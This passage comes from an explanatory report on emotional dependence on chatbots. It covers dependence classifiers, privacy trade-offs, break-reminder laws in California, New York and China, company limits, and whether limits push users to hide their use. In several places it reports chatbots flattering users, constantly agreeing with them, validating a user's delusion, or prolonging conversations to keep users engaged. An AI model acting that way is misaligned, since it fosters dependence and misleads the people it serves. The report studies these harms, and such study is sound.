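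The study provides less evidence about which signal comes first. Messages expressing romantic interest predicted more than twice as many later messages in the same conversation, in an analysis that adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came. At any given point, such as halfway through, a long conversation has more messages left than a short one. The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not whether they make people stay longer.

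The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. Moore and colleagues say their list describes what happened to these people and cannot be used to tell delusional conversations from others. Someone writing a novel about a conscious robot might send many of the same messages.

The software's errors are a further problem. In a random sample of 280 checks, it gave a positive result 49 times, and the researchers agreed with only 19 of those results. It also missed six of the 25 cases they identified. Its sensitivity was therefore 76% and its specificity about 88%. In the earlier illustration, a classifier for dependent users with those error rates would find 1,140 of the 1,500 dependent users but wrongly flag more than 117,000 others. Its precision would be about 1%, lower than the best possible result for the time rule.

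Rating a whole person differs from rating a message, and a company could build a better classifier with more data. But the result depended heavily on the assumed specificity of 99%. Reading conversations finds dependent users better than counting hours only if the software rarely mistakes ordinary conversations for signs of dependence.

### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Anthropic's privacy protections work for studying how common a problem is, but a company can't help Joan unless it connects the result to her account. It would then hold a record suggesting that she is emotionally dependent, which might be wrong. In the illustration, the better classifier wrongly labels more than seven people as dependent for every dependent user it finds.

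Human review could correct some of those labels, but a stranger would have to read the conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. Such review is easier to justify when someone may be about to kill themselves than when an adult asks for too much reassurance. Even developing a classifier requires people to read some examples. Anthropic used conversations that users had shared by clicking the feedback button. This respects those users' choice, but their conversations may not represent everyone else's.

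To detect a habit like Joan's, a company also has to keep track of what she said in earlier chats. OpenAI now does this for the most serious risks. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A similar system for dependence would have to cover much more of ordinary life, including quarrels, insecurities and romantic messages. Users who knew about it might confide less, reword their messages or move to another service.

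Companies can intrude less on users' privacy by studying the chatbot instead of the user. A company can check a sample of the model's replies to learn whether an update has made it more flattering, without building a record of anyone's emotional state. It could use Adler's classifiers for agreement and flattery to do this.

### What the logs leave out

Conversations contain only hints about whether a user has anyone else to turn to. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users seemed to have some human support and to use Claude to fill the gaps in it. About a quarter seemed to have lost or rejected their other support. These ratings depend on what users happened to tell Claude, and someone who never mentions friends may still have several.

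Evidence that a user is talking to other people can be misleading too. On the first evening, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic about the new mathematics and encouraged him. They were judging the idea from ChatGPT's account of it, so they weren't an independent check, but a classifier might have labeled this a healthy habit of seeking outside opinions.

In person, Brooks's colleagues saw his work slipping, his 13-year-old son found him withdrawn, and his brother told him to snap out of it. OpenAI's logs contained some of this only because Brooks described it to ChatGPT. He also told ChatGPT that he had begun "downplaying" his beliefs to his brother, so his brother, the one person pressing him to stop, was getting a less accurate account than the chatbot was.

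## Do time limits and break reminders reduce harm?

Time limits can cut the hours people spend on a product, but there is little evidence that they make people less dependent on a chatbot. Reminders are even weaker, since a user can dismiss one and carry on. Governments and companies have adopted both, and their rules differ in who gets a reminder and what triggers it.

### California and New York

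California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires break reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have required operators to tell every user that the chatbot was artificially generated, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Under the final law, adults get a notice only if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300, a bill considered in 2026 to amend the law, lists the three-hour reminder for known minors as existing law.

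The clause in LegiScan's *Bill Text* requires a reminder "by default" during "continuing" interactions, which suggests that an operator could let a teenager switch the reminder off. The clause also doesn't say how long a pause must be before the count restarts, so someone who chats for two and a half hours, eats dinner and chats for another two might never see a reminder. An operator that doesn't know a user is 15 has no duty to remind them.

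New York's law covers adults as well as minors, but the notice it requires only tells people that they are not communicating with a human. It doesn't have to suggest a break.

Neither notice depends on how the person is doing. California will start collecting data from operators in July 2027, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as reports of how many times operators referred users to crisis services, which won't show whether a break reminder led anyone to take a break.

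### China's two triggers

China's measures on "human-like interaction services" came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless these involve such interaction.

Marek's coding assistant is therefore exempt. Joan's chatbot is harder to classify because she uses a general product for something emotional. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, what it recognises affects its replies, and it responds in a "structured empathetic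 style". Joan's conversations might well pass that test. But Hong proposed it when the measures were a draft, and the final text requires the emotional interaction to be ongoing.

Published summaries differ on who must receive China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps providers must take when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. On that reading, a user who shows no such signs could chat all day without receiving a reminder.

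The regulation doesn't support this reading. In the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 sets out the two duties in separate sentences. Under the first, a provider that finds a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. The second requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and it doesn't mention dependence.

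钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article from the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, also states the two-hour rule without making it conditional on dependence. The December 2025 draft treated dependence and two hours of use as separate triggers, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The two-hour reminder therefore applies to every user of a covered service.

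| Rule | Who gets the notice | Trigger | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | Three hours of continuing interaction | Take a break, and this is not a human |
| New York | All users of AI companions | Start of an interaction (at most once a day), then every three hours | This is not a human |
| China, time | All users of covered services | Every two hours of continuous use | Watch how long you are spending |
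| China, dependence | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction | The provider notices the signs | This content comes from an AI |

China's second trigger is the only one in the table that concerns dependence, and it could in principle apply to someone like Joan. But Article 18 doesn't define excessive dependence, so each provider must decide what counts. The required response is also mild, since a person who can't send a text message without a chatbot's approval would only be told that they are talking to a chatbot.

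Joan already knows that. In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't significantly change how much its agreement swayed them. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted by 钟, says that as conversations go on, children may care less about whether they are talking to a machine and more about whether they get a response and feel better.

Other articles of the measures may matter more. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. Article 19 requires them to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not to prolong the conversation to keep the user there. These duties concern how the product behaves, so they could protect even someone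 who uses it for twenty minutes a day.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it endangered someone's life or health and harm resulted. Regulators can also order it to stop providing the service, which would cost a large company far more.

### What companies have introduced

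OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. One version tells users that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is "a good time for a break", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. The reminders appear during "long sessions", but OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how it shows them, so outsiders have no fixed threshold to check.

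OpenAI also said it judges success by whether people return, not by how long they stay, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*. That removes one reason to prolong a conversation, but it is less reassuring for people whose problem is returning too often. Someone who visits forty times a day for thirty seconds each time would count as a success by this measure and would never see a break reminder.

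In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and can turn off voice mode and memory. For adults, Anthropic has been testing a feature that helps Claude users look back over their use and consider whether to cut down, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you're using it too much*. A summary of the past month could show Joan a habit that she couldn't see in any single session, if it includes what she asked for as well as how often.

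Character.AI went furthest, limiting under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended chat with its characters in October 2025. It lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended such chat for minors by 25 November. Because the cap was a step towards removal, it wasn't in place long enough to show what a lasting two-hour limit would do.

In China, companies changed their apps as the measures took effect, and a reporter tested several of them for 北京日报's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), a report in the newspaper *Beijing Daily*. Maoxiang and Zhumengdao had added a reminder after two hours. Some of the limits for minors were much stricter than the national rules:

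- Zhumengdao allowed minors 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes.
- Xingye shut minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.
- EVE stopped serving minors altogether.

These limits apply only if the app knows a user's age. On Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye, the reporter could register and start chatting without an immediate identity check. When the reporter claimed in a Maoxiang chat to be 13, a warning appeared, but users could close it and continue. Minors can also pass for adults, for example by using a parent's identity card.

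### Do reminders change what people do?

Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had tested either China's or California's approach at scale. The best evidence on reminders comes from field experiments with phones.

*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) followed 71 people for eight weeks. Its app used machine learning to predict when someone was overusing their phone and intervened then, instead of after a fixed period. The app adapted to users' feedback, and one version showed them why it had intervened. The adaptive versions chose better moments than simpler methods, and people were more receptive to them, especially when the app included an explanation. Visits to overused apps fell by about 7–9%.

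The effect is real but small. If Joan cut her forty visits by 8%, she would still make about 37. The result also suggests that the fixed timers in the three laws are crude, since a notice at two or three hours may arrive when the person is absorbed and least willing to stop.

Making a product slightly worse to use may work better than interrupting the user. University of Michigan Engineering's *Managing screen time by making phones slightly more annoying to use* describes software that delays a phone's response to taps and swipes, giving people time to consider whether to continue. In a five-week field experiment, it reduced time on the apps people had chosen to restrict by about 16% more than lockouts after a set time. A chatbot company could imitate this by slowing the chatbot's replies late in a long session, but Marek would find that maddening and might switch to a competitor's product.

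People who join such experiments usually want to use their phones less. A reminder can help someone act on a decision they have already made, but a legally required reminder also goes to people who haven't made one. YouTube introduced bedtime reminders in the US years ago and turned them on automatically for minors in 2023. It is still unclear how well they work, and teenagers can scroll past them, according to Fast Company Middle East's *YouTube is doubling down on ‘bedtime’ reminders*.

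Phone experiments also measure use, not dependence. We can learn little about limits from the chatbot trials that did measure dependence, because their participants chatted so briefly. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a two-hour reminder would rarely if ever have appeared. Emotional dependence still rose among those who used the chatbot most. If this holds for ordinary users, much of the increase happens well below any legal threshold.

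Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a time limit. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks made people less lonely, which is some evidence that restricting use can help. But a two-hour cap would not have changed most participants' use, and those who reported the most hours benefited no more than the others. A cap aimed at heavy users would therefore have missed many of the people who benefited from stopping.

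### What happened when China limited gaming

China restricts how long minors can play online games, which goes further than any of the chatbot rules. In 2019 it limited them to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

The largest study of the 2019 limits found no sign that they reduced heavy play. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play from accounts in China. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the limits took effect, an account was about 14% more likely than before to show heavy play in a given week.

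Studies of the 2021 rule, by contrast, found high compliance and less play among minors, although one found no improvement in schooling or health.

These results can all be true. The first reason is that Zendle and colleagues couldn't separate minors from adults, who were free to play as long as they liked. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 heavy accounts belonged to minors and that the rule stopped half of them. The total would fall by 50, or 5%. If the number of heavy adult accounts rose by 6% over the same months, that would add 54 accounts and hide the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the limits didn't reduce heavy play overall, but much weaker evidence about their effect on minors.

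The 2021 rule was also much stricter, allowing a 15-year-old about three hours of play a week, compared with more than ten under the 2019 limits. Ninety minutes a day may have been close to what many minors already played, but the later rule required most keen players to change their habits. The games differed too. Zendle and colleagues had data from one part of the industry, and a large publisher with strict identity checks might have had a different result.

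The finding on schooling and health concerns a later step, whether playing less helps children. Less gaming improves a child's marks only if the child spends the time on something better for them, such as homework or sleep, and a teenager who can't play on a Tuesday may watch videos instead. It improves their health only if gaming was harming it. Ballou and colleagues found no clear link between playtime and well-being among adult Switch players, so it would not be surprising if removing playtime made little difference to most children. An average could still hide large gains among a few children who had been playing until dawn.

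Compliance figures may also be too high if some minors played on adults' accounts, because researchers would then count them as having stopped.

China's experience with gaming limits suggests that a strict limit tied to verified identity can reduce chatbot use, but that less use doesn't necessarily mean less harm. A gaming limit at least directly restricts the activity that worries parents. With a chatbot, the worry may be a single question that takes a minute to ask, such as whether to trust a brother.

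### The cost of losing a companion

A limit can cause distress when it takes away something a person relies on. The best-known case is a February 2023 update to Replika that stopped the app's companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues at Harvard Business School (2024), found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn and to value the new companion less than the old one. In further experiments, users said they would mourn losing their companion more than losing various other products.

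The app still worked, and people could talk to it for as long as they liked, but they had lost a familiar personality. The man in Vecchione and colleagues' interviews whose chatbot partner depended on a discontinued OpenAI model had a similar experience. A company that thinks of access only in hours could easily overlook this loss.

China's new rules for minors, which prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18, create the same kind of loss. Young users told Beijing Daily that after they identified themselves as minors, characters they had known for a long time disappeared from their pages and they could no longer talk to them. Article 20 requires a provider to warn users before it ends a service, or to announce the closure promptly if it can't warn them in advance. A 15-year-old whose account switches to a mode for minors may get no warning, because the service continues.

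A restriction may be right even if users grieve. People grieve for relationships that were bad for them, and a few weeks of sadness may be worth it for someone who then goes back to their friends. But grief is a reason to prepare people for the loss. When Kirk and colleagues gave participants the chance to say goodbye to their AI before the servers closed, 44% did so without being paid. A company could offer the same chance, give several weeks' notice and let users save their conversations. Character.AI's falling daily limit gave its younger users some time to prepare.

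Daily caps have a similar but smaller drawback. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese pupils, described by 钟, nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them. A child with a 40-minute limit could run out of time partway through describing a bad day. The cap does less damage if the child can then talk to a parent.

### What limits are good for

Some arguments for time limits apply whether or not the limits reduce dependence. A limit is simple to write and easy to check. A regulator can test a two-hour limit, for example, by opening the app and waiting two hours. Checking whether a company correctly identifies "excessively dependent" users is harder. A minister can also defend one rule for everyone without explaining why software classified one adult as too attached and another not.

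Time limits also don't require a company to read conversations, but this privacy advantage shrinks when a rule covers only minors, because the company then has to find out users' ages. The companion apps EVE and MoMood require users to verify their identity, and MoMood requires adults to give a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some users may find this more intrusive than a program that scans their messages for signs of distress.

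Showing a break reminder to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Marek isn't dependent, but if he saw a reminder three times a day, he would lose only a few seconds. A two-hour cap that ended his working day at 11 a.m. would be far more disruptive. A weak signal such as hours of use can therefore justify a reminder for everyone without justifying a cap on adults. However, reminders become less useful if they appear so often that people learn to close them unread.

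The strongest case for limits concerns sleep, because a person who chats until 3 a.m. loses sleep whatever the conversation is about. A mother interviewed by 钟 described a young son who talked to an AI late into the night, refused to go to bed, became irritable, and lost interest in playing outside. She also said the AI's constant agreement had made it harder for him to tell when other people meant well, a problem that an earlier bedtime might not have solved.

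For protecting sleep, the time of day matters more than the total time spent. A two-hour cap lets a teenager chat from 1 to 3 a.m., but Xingye's 10 p.m. closure and the quiet hours in ChatGPT's parental controls don't allow this. A curfew on one product may still achieve little if the phone stays in the bedroom. In 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) found that the policy had no practical effect on how much teenagers used the internet. The government abolished the rule a decade after introducing it.

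## Do measures aimed at heavy users lead them to hide their use?

One objection to time limits is that they may push heavy use out of sight instead of reducing it. Suppose that Owen, an invented user, talks to a companion app for five hours a night because he is lonely, and the app begins to cut him off after two. The argument has three steps:

1. The limit makes Owen ashamed of his use, or makes it costly to carry on openly.
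2. He is still lonely, so he still wants to talk.
3. He hides his use. He might tell his family or therapist that he has cut down, spread his conversations over several accounts, or move to a less careful provider.

If Owen doesn't mind the limit, or finds after a week that he would rather phone his brother, he has nothing to hide and the argument fails. There is some evidence for each step, but no published trial appears to have tested whether people hide more of their chatbot use when it is limited. The claim that limits lead to hiding is therefore still a plausible hypothesis.

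### How much people already hide

Many people keep their chatbot use secret even when no one has limited it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, distinguished two degrees of secrecy. In "passive non-disclosure", a person doesn't mention using a chatbot but would admit it if asked. In "active concealment", they would hide it even then. Owen's therapist could uncover the first kind of secret just by asking, but not the second.

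In an experiment from December 2023 to January 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each of 300 US chatbot users one of six tasks and asked them to imagine using a chatbot for it. The table gives the share who at least somewhat agreed that they would keep quiet about this use, or hide it even if asked.

| Imagined task | Would not mention it | Would hide it even if asked |
|---|---|---|
| General information search | 40% | 16% |
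| Creative writing | 66% | 52% |
| Academic writing | 70% | 50% |
| Schoolwork | 62% | 50% |
| Work tasks | 68% | 46% |
| Social connection, such as personal messages | 92% | 70% |

Participants gave the most secretive answers about the task closest to Joan's habit of having a chatbot approve her messages. The experiment found no significant link between how often participants used chatbots and how secretive they were.

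Fear of other people's judgement accounted for about 89% of the task's effect on active concealment. Only 10% of those who imagined using a chatbot for schoolwork had moral doubts about it, but 70% thought others would consider it unethical or inappropriate. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and attitudes have probably changed as chatbots have become more common.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. It covered 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% often chatted with an AI romantic companion. Among respondents who often chatted or roleplayed with one, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it, 11% thought their partner had some idea of it, and 14% thought their partner knew most of it.

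The 30% whose partners don't know about their chatbot use is a share of frequent users, not of all young couples. One in seven partnered young adults often use a chatbot. Deseret News reported that figure as the share with a "secret and frequent" attachment to one, but the share who use one often and whose partner doesn't know is closer to one in 20 of everyone surveyed.

Another widely repeated figure, 69%, has an unclear base. In their summary, Willoughby and colleagues describe it as the share of users who thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. In the body of the report, it is the share among only those frequent users who were hiding their use, which would be about 38% of all frequent users if hiding includes partial disclosure. The summary and the body also differ on the share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings with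 AI than with people, which is 68% in one and 88% in the other, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Half of the regular users surveyed thought their partner would react well to learning of their chatbot use. But among those who had not fully disclosed their use, 52% thought their partner would disapprove. About 42% of frequent users said that keeping their use secret took little or no effort.

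The survey can't show that limits cause secrecy, since Willoughby and colleagues did not ask about limits. It also concerns romantic AI companions and human romantic partners. Someone might hide an AI girlfriend from their wife for reasons that wouldn't stop them from telling a therapist about long evenings with a chatbot.

Use can also go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts but 5% of the parents'. The researchers argue that parents can notice hours of chatting every night, while venting about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. A time limit might therefore remove the one sign that would have prompted a parent to ask questions.

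### Does a limit make people ashamed?

Shame about chatbot use is common even without limits on use. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found it among Replika users, who faced judgement for seeking emotional support, and ChatGPT users, who felt criticised for using AI in their work or studies. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) uses the term "closeted intimacy" for hiding AI relationships from friends and family to avoid being called delusional. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a person with an AI partner told their adult children that the AI was for business.

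One case comes close to showing every step from a limit to hidden use, but with friends' criticism in place of the limit. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is based on interviews with 16 young adults who had AI partners. One man's friends were strongly against AI, and he felt unable to stop using it, so he told them he didn't use it. He hated "living a lie" and said he was honest about everything else.

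However, disapproval doesn't always lead people to hide their use. A participant in *Large Language Lovers*, whose husband asked them to end their AI relationship, told him that the companion was very important to them and that they loved him. Whether people hide their use may depend on how safe they feel refusing, which would vary between families.

These cases involve pressure from people. The best evidence on pressure from a provider comes from *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026), which reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. One said ChatGPT's safety system took over a conversation, changed its tone and displayed a blue badge. The user "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling" and said it felt like a punishment. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which gave legal and medical warnings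 without changing how the chatbot spoke.

So a safety measure can make a user feel ashamed, but this one responded to what the user had said rather than how long they had been talking. A notice that two hours have passed is less personal and might just annoy Owen. A lockout that affects only the heaviest users could feel more like an accusation.

### Does the need remain?

The second step assumes that restricting people's use of a chatbot doesn't remove their reason for using it. This seems right for some people. Seven of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* broke up with an AI companion, and five of them went back. One returned after about a year because he was lonely. Another couldn't stay away for more than a few days and compared the experience to taking drugs.

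Others stopped needing the chatbot. One student had turned to an AI partner to cope with exams and lost interest when they were over. A woman who had started after a break-up deleted the app about two months later, by which time she was seeing more of her friends. In both cases, the need faded before the use did. A time limit reduces use first. It would free three hours of Owen's night without giving him company.

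The time people gain by using chatbots less can still help them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely, but they had volunteered to stop.

A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) suggests that only a minority of users strongly need the chatbot. Researchers asked 1,000 US adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes how they would feel if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. About 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. If they predicted correctly, most could accept a limit without much trouble, and any hiding would come mainly from those who depend on the chatbot most.

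When companies take away a chatbot or some of its features, some users are clearly distressed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, removed features and restricted access. In Reddit communities devoted to the products, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the changes. The reaction tended to be worse when a change disrupted the relationship more or came with little help for users. But apart from changes that ended access altogether, the study included only those that users had reacted badly to, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical change. A daily cap that leaves the companion intact is also a smaller loss than most of the changes studied.

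### Where people go

Most of the evidence that users move elsewhere comes from services that closed or withdrew companions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese social network RedNote from the months around the start of China's new rules. Several large providers had removed companions users had created. Some users copied their chat histories and character descriptions to another service. Others tried to rebuild the companion with software on their own computers, and some gave up or cut down.

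Moving a companion was difficult and often disappointing. A companion could keep its name and history but no longer seem to remember the relationship, and one user felt they had lost their lover a second time. Running a model at home required equipment and skill that many people lacked. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, describes users for whom moving made no sense because they believed their companion existed only in that model.

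The most attached users may therefore be the least able to leave, and they may put up with a lot to stay. Some of the RedNote users said they would have tolerated time reminders, identity checks or reasonable charges if they could have kept their companions. In the interviews by Eom and colleagues, the participants who talked about switching were those less tied to one platform.

None of this shows that limits send people to less careful providers. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the safety of the old and new services, and because they selected posts for variety, their study can't show how many people moved. No provider can monitor a model run on a home computer, but few people are likely to set one up because of a two-hour cap.

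There is even less evidence about people who spread their use over several accounts. The closest evidence is about age limits. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could easily sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and that there were anecdotal reports of them still getting in. A teenager who does this avoids the limit but also loses the protections for minors, because the company now treats them as an adult.

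A provider can't settle the question with its own logs, because they don't show use of other chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested on-screen warnings about the risks of using ChatGPT and Claude, logged only the supported chatbots, so the researchers couldn't see whether participants had turned to others. A proper test would randomly assign heavy users to a limit or to no limit, record their use of every chatbot on all their devices, and ask them in confidence what they had told their families and therapists. It would still miss use on borrowed phones, and people who hide their use may refuse to take part.

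### Reminders for isolated users

Reminders give people less reason to hide their use than lockouts do, because they don't stop anyone from chatting. But public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that legally required reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt isolated users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their commentary, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

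The laws are based on the assumption that people will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot has no feelings. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding makes people feel closer, so reminding them that the listener is a machine might lead them to confide more and become more attached.

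They also argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't a person can be painful, because someone whose only support comes from it may feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they warn, a reminder could encourage a user to consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its world. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to do this.

The first part of the argument is stronger, because telling Owen something he already knows seems unlikely to change his behaviour. The second part is plausible but untested, and one message isn't enough evidence that a reminder would have made a difference. The commentary is also about people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. A clear correction, especially an early one, might still help users like those in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, who treated chatbots as people.

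Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are less risky in conversations that aren't emotionally intense, and they do not propose abolishing them. A fixed three-hour timer, however, could go off just as someone is describing a bereavement. The two researchers want research into when to send reminders and when to pause them. They also want researchers to find the best wording and to learn how reminders affect the growth of emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

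### When hiding looks like success

If people do hide their use, a company could mistake the result for an improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product has 1,000 heavy users and 100 of them are dependent. The company introduces a limit that drives away 40 of the dependent users and 45 of the other 900, and all 85 carry on just as heavily elsewhere.

| | Before the limit | What the company sees afterwards | What is true afterwards |
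|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 915 | 1,000 |
| Dependent heavy users | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Share who are dependent | 10% | 6.6% | 10% |

The company could truthfully report that the number of dependent heavy users on its product had fallen by 40%, even though nobody had improved. The 40 who left might be worse off if their new provider does less to protect them.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the most attached users can't bear to leave their companions, so only 5 of the 100 dependent users leave, along with 90 of the others. The company would then find that 95 of the remaining 905 users, or 10.5%, are dependent. The limit would appear to have made heavy users slightly more dependent, when it had only driven away a larger share of the less attached users.

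Splitting accounts distorts the figures even if nobody leaves. If the company defines heavy use as more than four hours a day and Owen divides his five hours equally between two accounts, the company counts him as two customers, neither of them a heavy user.

The company's data would look the same if the 40 dependent users had recovered and stopped using chatbots. To tell the difference, the company would have to follow all of the original 1,000 people, including those who left. It could contact a random half of the 85 who left. If about 20 of them were still dependent, that would suggest that about 40 of the 85 were. But people who left to avoid attention are probably the least likely to answer, so this estimate could be too low.

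### Would looking for dependence cause less hiding?

Replacing a time limit with a search for signs of dependence might not stop users from hiding their use. A system that looks for dependence has to examine what Owen said, which may be what he most wants to keep private, whereas a timer records only that he was online for five hours.

People often tell chatbots things they hide from everyone else. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 39% said they occasionally told AI things they would not tell other people. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues felt judged whenever they talked to a real person, even when they weren't being judged, but felt no shame with a chatbot. Willoughby told Deseret News that people who see nothing wrong with their AI romances still wouldn't want a partner to read the transcripts. In an earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues, 37 of 125 examples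 of secret use were meant to protect sensitive content, such as health questions, rather than to hide the use of AI itself.

Exposure could be dangerous for some users. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes LGBTQ+ people who used chatbots to get away from other people's scrutiny. Those who had not yet come out could benefit most from that privacy, but a leak could also harm them most. One participant feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. Telling someone with that fear that software is reading their messages to check on their well-being is unlikely to reassure them.

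Not everyone would respond to monitoring by hiding their use. Several of the companion users interviewed by Eom and colleagues assumed that companies were already collecting their data and carried on anyway. Some with the technical skill ran models on their own computers instead. Monitoring might therefore change little for most people but miss a few who care most about privacy.

Nobody appears to have directly compared how time limits and dependence detectors affect hiding. Time limits may cause more of it among people like Owen, who run into them every night. A dependence detector could also lead Joan to hide her use. If a notice told her that she had asked for approval of 40 messages this week, she might take the next one to a different app or pretend to be asking for a friend. What happens after detection probably matters more than which signal a company uses. Owen has little reason to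 hide his use if the only result is a private suggestion he can ignore, but a strong one if he could face a lockout, a call to his parents or a permanent mark on his account.

### Giving people less reason to hide

One option is a private self-check, with a few questions whose answers stay on the user's device. The best questions would cover more than hours of use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defined dependence partly by what had become secondary to the chatbot. Owen might be asked when he last turned down an invitation in order to chat, and Joan when she last sent a difficult message without the chatbot's approval.

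A self-check gives people nothing to evade, but it reaches only those willing to use it and relies on their judgement, which may be impaired. It also gives the company no figures, so a regulator couldn't use it to find out whether dependence was falling. Confidential surveys by outside researchers could provide some of that information.

A company could offer help without singling anyone out by putting advice about sleep, loneliness and cutting down on chatbot use in the ordinary menu. If it contacts individual users, a plain notice that leaves the conversation as it is seems less likely to shame them than a sudden change in the chatbot's tone. An offer of help might mention a helpline or suggest showing a few conversations to a friend, and let the user decline without losing access. Some situations, such as an immediate risk of suicide, need a stronger response even if it makes a few people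 more guarded.

If a company has to restrict access, warning users first may reduce the harm. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. A warning also gives users time to tell someone what is happening.

Families can also make it easier for children to be open about their chatbot use. Of the parents' posts that Berkane and colleagues analysed, 39% described restricting a child's use and 37% described supervising it, but only 3% described using the chatbot together. The researchers advise parents to talk with their children about how they use chatbots instead of relying on monitoring. Teenagers have less reason to hide their use if they expect their parents to discuss it with them rather than take the app away.

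Leaving all of this to users would be unfair, because their fear of being judged is sometimes justified. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed posted a screenshot of a chat with their companion and received death threats. Several interviewees had stopped discussing their use openly, which cut them off from outsiders who might have helped them think about it critically. Communities of fellow users can ease the isolation. *The AI Amplifier Effect* describes people with AI partners who made real friends in such communities and heard views other than their chatbot's. But members who all depend on the same product may be slow to tell one another to stop.

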